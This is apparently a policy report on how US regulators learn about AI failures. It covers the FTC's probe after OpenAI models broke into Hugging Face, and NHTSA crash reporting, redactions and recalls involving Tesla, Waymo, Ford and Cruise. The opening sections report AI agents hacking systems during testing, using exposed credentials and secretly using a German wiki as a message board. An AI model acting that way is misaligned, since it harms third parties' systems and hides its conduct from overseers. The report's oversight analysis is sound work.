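| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public, including about the signs in May |
| 14 October | The FTC demanded documents | The companies, and the press a day later |

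There is no sign that the FTC learned of the incident through its own channels. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions notifying a regulator. Hugging Face told law enforcement agencies but did not name them. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the federal authorities. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). A later Reuters story on the website of Ted Lieu's office describes the briefing as being about OpenAI's disclosure. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) also cited OpenAI's public account in a 31 July letter requesting a briefing.

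Someone may have called the FTC confidentially. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), nothing required a call, because Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents and state laws didn't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

If the FTC was already investigating by early July, it had the power to demand reports from OpenAI of models breaking their restrictions. One OpenAI team had known about such behaviour since late May. But FTC staff would have had to know to ask for these reports, and the documented demands came 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the behaviour publicly.

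### Incidents the companies had not announced

Several other incidents reached the public without any visible help from a US regulator. Anthropic found three by searching its own records, as described earlier. In August, outside testers reported more, including 19 actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models documented by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about its agents using a German wiki as a message board. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

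On 26 September, Axios reported that the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents, some of them previously unknown to the public. Walker summarised that report on the day the FTC confirmed its investigation. Two days earlier, Florida's attorney general had cited it when asking a court to restrain OpenAI, so law enforcement was already using the report before any compelled document became public.

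The number is a poor measure of how many serious incidents there were. In one search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but found only four models that had reached the open internet. Most of the tens of thousands could also turn out to be harmless. Unlike the public, the FTC can ask for the companies' conclusions about each one.

### What compelled documents could add

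OpenAI's voluntary account already describes in technical detail how the models behaved and how their conduct changed during training. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. All of this was public seven weeks before the FTC sent its demands.

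But OpenAI chose what to include. On 28 July it said that models had used exposed passwords or keys on other services in a small number of cases, and that it had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had done more than first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete for innocent reasons. The FTC could use the original logs and messages to check whether that was true here. It could also see what the team that noticed the problem in May wrote down and who read it.

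The FTC could also compare those records with what the companies told customers. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception case, which would require a misleading claim or omission that mattered to consumers. The break-in alone might not support such a case. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, and the models' main victim was another company. According to Reuters, Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone. To bring an unfairness case on that basis, the FTC would need to show actual or likely injury to consumers, as the Rytr order emphasised.

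The FTC can't learn about a failure that nobody has noticed by demanding documents, unless someone searches for it. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations knew about the first three break-ins until the week Anthropic announced them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic didn't find another incident, from January, until August. FTC staff could hardly read 481 million transcripts themselves. They would depend on the developer, or on outside experts with similar tools, to search the transcripts, so they would need to ask how the search worked and what it could have missed.

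### Confidentiality and its costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. The models in the Hugging Face incident exploited software flaws that the makers hadn't known about. Publishing the details before the makers could fix the flaws would have helped criminals attack other users of the software. Test logs can also contain personal data, or training methods that a rival could copy.

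Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to cooperate. If anything a company gave the FTC could become public, its lawyers would fight more demands in court and its engineers might put less in writing. Developers might also share less with outside evaluators if the evaluators' notes could become public through the FTC. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, needed OpenAI's cooperation for the independent investigation they published of the Hugging Face incident.

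An investigation is also not a finding of guilt. Anthropic received the demand 12 days before its prospectus became public. Releasing selected internal emails then could have cost the company a great deal of money, even if the FTC later found no violation.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that in July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, so he had something to gain. But other AI executives wanted more information too, according to Fortune (2026).

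Later events support him. Anthropic did not begin the search that found three break-ins by its models until OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had reported it only to the FTC, in confidence, Anthropic might not have searched then, and the organisations whose systems its models had entered might not have found out. The FTC could have warned other developers in general terms, but only if it had recognised that the problem might extend beyond OpenAI.

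Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the FTC. Outsiders would have little chance of finding out if staff failed to act on a warning or demanded documents for political reasons. Walker reports that Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A company that had called for such rules might suspect that the FTC was investigating it because of its views, and the public can't compare the FTC's questions with its stated purpose unless someone releases the demand.

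The reasons for secrecy are strongest for unfixed flaws, personal data and training methods. They are much weaker for the number of confirmed incidents, when staff noticed them, and whether anyone told senior managers, but the confidentiality rules also cover the documents containing those facts. If the FTC closes the investigation without bringing a case or publishing a report, the public may never learn how many of the tens of thousands of potential incidents were real, unless the companies or their employees choose to say.

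## How NHTSA's crash reporting order works and what it misses

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes without waiting for a request, whereas the FTC has to ask for a company's records of a failure. NHTSA publishes most of the information it receives under the order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. According to IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road safety institute, the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for the vehicles it covers.

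### From the crash to the data file

The order currently applies only to the 106 companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, including carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye. Private owners don't have to report anything.

A crash counts if it happens on a public road in the US and an impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, its company may have to report the crash because the braking contributed to it.

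The automation must also have been in use within the 30-second window, which runs to the end of the crash. Failed attempts to switch it on count as use. The window applies even if the software disengaged before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control a moment earlier. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for drivers confused about whether they or the car is in control.

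What the company has to do next depends on the outcome and the type of system:

| Outcome | ADS | Level 2 ADAS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
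| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. If the company later learns materially new information about an injury, the damage or certain other fields in a five-day report, it must file an update the following month. The company can be fined up to $27,874 per day for a late, incomplete or false report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has penalised Cruise for incomplete reports.

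Companies use the form to report the vehicle's make, model and year, the place and time of the crash, the road surface, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand, the worst injury, and how they found out about the crash. NHTSA publishes the answers monthly, after removing the exact day and part of the vehicle's identification number. The form has no field for which part of the software failed or what the company has since changed. NHTSA says companies can add relevant information to the narrative, a free-text account of the crash, and that it tracks safety fixes separately through recalls. The narrative is therefore usually the only place where a reader could learn how an automated system went wrong.

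### What the 2025 amendment dropped

NHTSA relaxed or removed several requirements:

- Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They now have five days for the first report.
- They no longer report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed but nobody went to hospital, no air bag deployed and no vulnerable road user was struck.
- They no longer report minor ADS crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was $1,000 or less.
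- When two companies are responsible for the same vehicle, only one normally has to report.
- A company with nothing to report no longer has to confirm this every month.
- The form has fewer fields.

The second change matters most for finding software faults early. Suppose the invented carmaker's lane-keeping software follows old markings at some roadworks and the car hits a barrier. The car has to be towed, but the air bags don't deploy and the driver is unhurt. Before June 2025 the carmaker would have had to report this crash, but it no longer has to. If the same fault later injures someone who needs hospital treatment, NHTSA will receive a report of that crash, but it will have missed the earlier warning.

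Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) made the same objection to the loss of tow-away reports. The group was relieved that the order had survived, because one of President Trump's transition teams had reportedly recommended abolishing it.

NHTSA's reasons for the other cuts are stronger. The agency explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its staff often didn't follow up on one-day reports for several days, and that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused investigators.

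### The three fields a company can withhold

A company can ask to withhold the system version, the narrative, or whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions by ticking a box beside the field and sending NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, it must bracket the words it considers confidential. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims "narrowly tailored", but if a claim is properly filed, it withholds the material until its chief counsel has ruled. A company that brackets the whole narrative can therefore keep all of it from the public until then.

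Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026. The company has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, and the software version and operating conditions in virtually all of them. As a result, the public can't read what happened in roughly 85% of reported Level 2 crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of their narratives.

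Tesla's robotaxi reports used to be just as empty, although Waymo, Zoox and other ADS operators published detailed accounts. In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported from its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Readers can now compare two versions of the same report.

In the first crash, in July 2025, a 2026 Model Y with the ADS engaged hit a metal fence at 8 mph and someone suffered a minor injury. According to the narrative, the car had stopped at the side of the street and wouldn't move on, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator then took control and drove it over a kerb and into the fence. Without the narrative, a reader of the redacted report would probably have concluded that the software drove into the fence.

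The table scores both versions on the same scale as Anthropic's prospectus, with 1 point for a specific answer and ½ for a partial one.

| Version | Which system? | What failure? | What conditions? | How often or how badly? | What safeguard? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
| With narrative | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4 |

Even the redacted version scores higher than most of the hazards in the prospectus, because the form requires a company to report a vehicle, a place and an injury. The fuller version loses half a point because its narrative omits the software version, and another half because it mentions the human backup but not what Tesla did to prevent a repeat. It also omits why the software got stuck, which an engineer at another robotaxi company would most want to know.

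The other narratives give details that the count of 17 crashes left out. In six crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the automated system drove into something stationary: a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Remote operators caused two. The remaining four involved a dog, a reversing car, a punctured tyre, and a Tesla that was rear-ended as it crept forward. Tesla has since filed four more reports, one about another collision with a remote operator in control, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

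Tesla had argued that publication would cause it financial harm because competitors could use the details to judge its progress. This is a plausible reason to withhold version numbers, which could show a rival how quickly the software improves. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold details of a crash in which a pedicab clipped a stationary car's mirror at a red light. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News.

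Outsiders can sometimes fill the gaps. Redacted reports still give the city, the time and the speed, and Electrek has used these to match nine of Tesla's Level 2 reports to fatal crashes in the local news. In one of these crashes, Texas police had suspected a medical emergency, and nobody had publicly mentioned driver assistance. Tesla reported that the system had been engaged and that the speed was 104 mph. The match doesn't show that the software caused the crash, because the driver might have taken over or pressed the accelerator, but the withheld narrative might settle the question.

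### Crashes the manufacturer doesn't hear about

A company can report only what it knows, and it has no duty to find out more. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate carmakers, examined the consequences in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It investigated two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Level 2 system from Ford that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads.

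On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, killing both of their drivers. Neither Ford braked or swerved before impact.

Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the second about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA as the order required. The cars could send data to Ford over a mobile connection, but Ford had not designed that system to detect reportable crashes, and the system didn't transmit whether the air bags had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car called emergency services automatically but sent Ford no indication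 that BlueCruise had been on.

The number of reports a carmaker files therefore depends heavily on its data connection to its vehicles. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents and cited vehicle data as a source for 83% of them. Ford reported 35 and cited vehicle data for two. One of those involved a test of experimental software, and in the other, the driver had told Ford about the incident, according to the description. Nine carmakers reported fewer than ten incidents each.

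The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems and possibly heavier use of driver assistance by Tesla's drivers explain such a large gap. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers could steer within a lane and control their own speed. The NTSB concluded that companies probably underreport Level 2 crashes and that NHTSA's database doesn't reflect their full extent. The order thus puts carmakers with good crash detection at a disadvantage, since they must report more crashes and look worse as a result.

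The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 vehicles to notify their manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. In its comment on the order's renewal, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a company able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find such crashes. NHTSA replied that notice already covers information from any source. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because Ford had no notice from any source until the forum post and the investigators' call.

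The NTSB's findings also show how much an investigation adds to a crash report. It found that Ford's driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, restarted its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road. In San Antonio, the driver had looked repeatedly at the car's screen for directions to a charging station. The system also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford and other carmakers could correct these faults, but NHTSA's form has no questions about them.

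Even investigators may lack data. In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise computer failed to save a record, and in the Philadelphia one, it saved only the last two seconds before impact. No federal rule requires carmakers to record whether a Level 2 system was on.

### Duplicates and errors

Each row in the published files is a report, so the same crash can appear more than once. In November 2021, for example, an SUV collided with a Waymo car in San Francisco. Waymo filed a report (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-1922*), and Transdev, another company subject to the order, filed one in the same words (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30531-1941*). Counting rows would count this crash twice. The test driver had already taken manual control and stopped the car, so the crash was in the data only because of the 30-second window.

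The 2025 amendment should reduce such duplicate reports, and NHTSA adds a code that links reports of the same incident. But the code can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Updating a report also creates another version of it.

Companies have sometimes recorded Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. The distinction matters because a Level 2 crash raises the question of whether the human was paying attention. NHTSA puts reports that don't identify the type of system in a separate file.

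NHTSA publishes the companies' answers as submitted, including their mistakes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 narrative that places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California. That error is harmless, but readers have no similar way to notice a wrong speed. NHTSA compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. It rejected suggestions that someone should verify each report first, because that would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh.

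### Why crash counts can't rank two systems

NHTSA's files give crash counts without mileage. Suppose that system A has 40 reported crashes and system B has 10. (All figures in this example are invented.) A newspaper might call A four times as dangerous. Whether it is depends on the mileage:

| | System A | System B, if it drove little | System B, if it drove a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 | 10 |
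| Miles driven | 20 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 10 | 1 |

In the first case, B crashes five times as often per mile as A, and in the second, half as often. The crash counts are the same in both cases, so a reader can't use them to tell which case is true. A has the lower crash rate only if it drove more than four times as far as B.

Mileage alone isn't enough if one company misses some of its crashes. Write *r* for the true number of reportable crashes per mile, *m* for the miles driven and *q* for the share of those crashes the company hears about. The number of reports is then:

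$$n = r \times m \times q$$

If B drove 10 million miles but its maker heard about only a quarter of its crashes, B actually had 40 crashes, or 4 per million miles. That is twice A's rate if A's maker detected every crash. Tesla filed 70 times as many reports as Ford, but this doesn't show which system is safer, because the order gives the public *n* for each company but not *m* or *q*.

The type of driving also affects crash rates, so a system used mainly on motorways should have fewer crashes per mile than one with equally good software that drives through city centres. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that crash counts combine how a system behaves with how widely and where people use it.

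Some people have taken the missing mileage from other sources. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have had 1.6 crashes over that distance at one crash per 500,000 miles, which Fortune gave as NHTSA's estimate for the average American. The robotaxis had crashed about eight times as often. But Tesla hadn't yet released its crash narratives, so nobody could separate serious failures from trivial contacts. Several of the crashes were bumps at 1 or 2 mph that a human driver might never report, which makes Tesla look worse in the comparison than it should.

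Waymo (2025) publishes its mileage alongside its crash reports, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate, but it still had to adjust its figures when the 2025 amendment changed which crashes must be reported. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

Several people who commented on the order in 2026 asked for more data. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) refused to add mileage. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can request mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable defence of the order's original purpose, since a single strange crash can point to a defect even when the crash rate is unknown. But to judge whether a pattern of crashes is unusual,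 the agency also needs to know how much driving produced it. Robotaxi operators could probably provide mileage easily because they run their own fleets. It would be harder for carmakers whose customers' cars send back little data.

NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses, because these would add to companies' work.

### What researchers have learned from the data

The most informative recent study, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), avoids the mileage problem by comparing the types of crash that ADS vehicles and human drivers have, without estimating how often either crashes. Jang combined NHTSA's old and new files into 2,450 distinct ADS incidents and used a language model to sort their narratives into the categories that the government uses for police-reported crashes.

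The clearest difference was in rear-end crashes above a minimum severity. Crashes between human drivers have one striking vehicle for each one struck, a ratio of 1. For ADS vehicles the ratio was 0.12, so they hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.23, but even its upper end is far below 1.

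This suggests that ADS vehicles are good at not hitting the car ahead, but it could also mean that they brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. Both would lower the ratio, and without mileage data, the study can't show how much each contributes.

Jang also found three problems with the data. Operators record driverless operation in different ways. Whether a vehicle gets towed depends partly on how a fleet recovers its cars, so a tow doesn't always indicate serious damage. And the number of people in the vehicles accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of ADS vehicles and crashes of human-driven vehicles. An empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be injured, so its crashes look milder regardless of how well the software drives.

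Researchers have to clean the files heavily before using them. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), an injury-prediction study, merged duplicate reports and removed unusable ones from the ADS file for July 2021 to June 2025, which left 1,477 crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched for patterns in 2,703 records of both kinds of system. Combining them gives a larger sample, but the Level 2 records come mostly from one company and leave out crashes that manufacturers never heard about, so a pattern in the data may reflect who reports rather than how the systems fail.

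NHTSA's own staff are cautious about these data. The presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) includes statistics on reported ADS crashes, with the caveat that "no safety claims are being made".

These studies depend on, or at least benefit from, crash narratives. Jang could classify ADS crashes in detail because most operators describe them. Nobody could do the same for Level 2 systems while Tesla withholds nearly all of its narratives.

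### The 2026 renewal

Like the FTC's larger studies, the order needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and NHTSA must estimate how much work it creates. The agency estimates 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and allows two hours for each: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager.

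NHTSA attributes 5,639 of the saved hours to duties it abolished. The rest comes from fewer or simpler reports, companies' greater experience, and better estimates, which don't reduce the actual work. The remaining burden averages about 175 hours per company, or roughly one month of one person's time, though Tesla's is presumably far higher.

NHTSA argues that the lighter order gives it the reports that have been most useful in its investigations and lets its staff concentrate on serious crashes. It kept the Level 2 requirements, despite one commenter's objection, because those reports had informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports supported the renewal but thought crash details should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential", though it accepted that some technical specifications might deserve protection. NHTSA replied that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business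 information, and promised to keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims. Its reply doesn't explain why Tesla's narratives should be confidential when GM and Ford publish similar ones.

OMB last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek to extend the approval. By 26 May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. That could matter, because people don't have to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number. Companies have kept reporting anyway. The Machine Record includes a Waymo report of a Los Angeles crash that September.

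Comments on the request closed in late June, and OMB doesn't seem to have announced a decision. NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form for now but plans to turn it into a regulation, which would give the public another chance to propose changes. The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it.

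## What NHTSA's defect investigations and recalls reveal

NHTSA's engineers use crash reports mainly to decide what to investigate. The Part 573 reports that companies file for recalls come closer to an engineer's account of a fault than any other documents the three agencies routinely make public.

### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects using owners' complaints, crash reports, news stories and manufacturers' data. Anyone can also petition it. In September 2026 a petitioner sent it three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. Staff opened a file in October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

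A full investigation has up to four stages:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, staff collect similar incidents and question the company to see whether there is a pattern.
2. In an engineering analysis, they study the cause more closely, with more data and sometimes their own tests.
3. The company recalls the vehicles. If it refuses, NHTSA can request a recall and eventually order one, but most companies act before that.
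4. If the repair may not have worked, NHTSA can open a recall query.

At each stage of an investigation, NHTSA can send companies questions that they must answer or face daily fines. It usually publishes these questions, whereas the FTC's 2023 questions to OpenAI became public only through a leak.

The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, including misuse that the maker could have foreseen. This is a broader view of a maker's responsibility for misuse than the FTC took in its Rytr order. But NHTSA can also drop a case in which software malfunctions. In July 2026, after more than four years, it closed an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, citing the low hazard the evidence had shown, according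 to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A company has five working days to file a Part 573 report after it decides that a defect exists. It must identify the vehicles or equipment, say how many there are, describe the defect and the danger, list the events that led to the decision, and explain the remedy. The form also has a field for the cause.

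### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after a media report that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents. The crash reporting order would not have revealed them, because the cars hadn't hit anything.

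Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while children might still be crossing. An engineer at another robotaxi company could use this explanation to check whether a similar rule might override the requirement to stop.

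The report is less informative about frequency. Between 25 September and 14 November, Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but a parent would want to know how often a Waymo car that meets a school bus passes it illegally. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this, but the report doesn't include the rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers.

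NHTSA's recall form asks what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. This is useful for a defect such as a badly welded axle, which may affect only some of the vehicles. Every copy of a program has the same fault, so Waymo answered 100% for all 3,067 vehicles. That figure doesn't show how often the fault made a car drive incorrectly, and the form doesn't require companies to report that.

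Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. Three days later, Austin's school district wrote to the company about 19 incidents, five of which had happened after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software, according to The Washington Times. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs the Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall. Waymo's board decided on the recall eight days later. The chronology in Waymo's report omits both the school district's letter and NHTSA's investigation, so a reader could easily think the company had acted on its own.

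More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB is investigating them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's filing, adds that the total is withheld from the filing and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

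Without the total, the public can't tell whether incidents became more or less frequent after the fix, though NHTSA and Waymo can. Suppose there were 60 incidents in the year after the fix was complete. (All figures here are invented.) If there were 40 in the two months before, the monthly rate fell from 20 to 5, even though most incidents came after the fix. If there were only 4 in those two months, the rate rose from 2 to 5.

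Even if the rate fell, the later incidents suggest Waymo's explanation was incomplete. The August change may have caused the first incidents while another weakness, such as a failure to detect stop arms, caused the rest.

### Waymo's recalls of 2026

The company's next reports explain less. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane. It is based on one event on 20 April, when an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The report doesn't explain why the software continued or what happened to the car next. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA acknowledged the recall with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and told the company to file an amended report.

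Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a fault involving roadworks, like the invented carmaker's. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on the freeway. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars were wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are different faults, since software with the first detects the cones but drives on, while software with the second fails to identify what they mark. Waymo may have found both, or it may not have known which was responsible in each case.

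The fix was a software update meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in them. Waymo completed it on 29 June and included no test results in its report. In November the company recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they could enter closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came days after an update intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

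The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update to fix this problem before it filed the recall, but it still had no remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes.

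### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her, trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, the company met with NHTSA and other officials and filed the first crash report required by the Standing General Order. The report described the collision but not the dragging. A follow-up report ten days later also omitted it.

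A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had planned to let officials see it in a video of the whole crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended at the impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It did so partly because it thought the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video at the first meeting.

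The fines came later and were small. California's utilities regulator imposed $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA $1.5 million that September. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid another $500,000 under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it complied with the terms. The loss of its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

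NHTSA's order relies on companies to describe their own crashes, and Cruise left out the most important fact about this one. The omission came to light because the car had recorded the crash and two agencies compared what they knew. If the crash had happened on an empty road and no one outside Cruise had seen the footage, NHTSA would have had little reason to doubt the reports. NHTSA might never re-examine a minor crash with a similar omission.

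In its November 2023 recall report, Cruise explained that the collision detection software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which made the car pull over instead of staying put. The error could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The report is one of the most specific public descriptions of an AI failure in any US filing. Cruise filed it within about five weeks of giving a false account of the crash, when it had already lost its permits and had nothing left to gain by withholding details.

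### Tesla's recall reports and its risk factors

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US, because of Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot driver assistance that keeps the car in its lane. The recall report stated that in certain circumstances the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Autosteer needs the driver's supervision, and the car wasn't doing enough to make drivers pay attention. Tesla added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspensions for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The recall report listed nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem.

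In its annual report the following month, Tesla told investors that its cars had been in accidents causing death or injury, and that accidents with Autopilot engaged attracted a lot of public attention. It said it faced claims and regulatory scrutiny over "misuse or claimed failures" of the technology. The passage doesn't mention inattentive drivers or weak alerts, and by pairing "misuse" with "claimed failures" Tesla avoids saying that anything was wrong with the design. The recall report, by contrast, describes misuse that Tesla's controls had failed to prevent.

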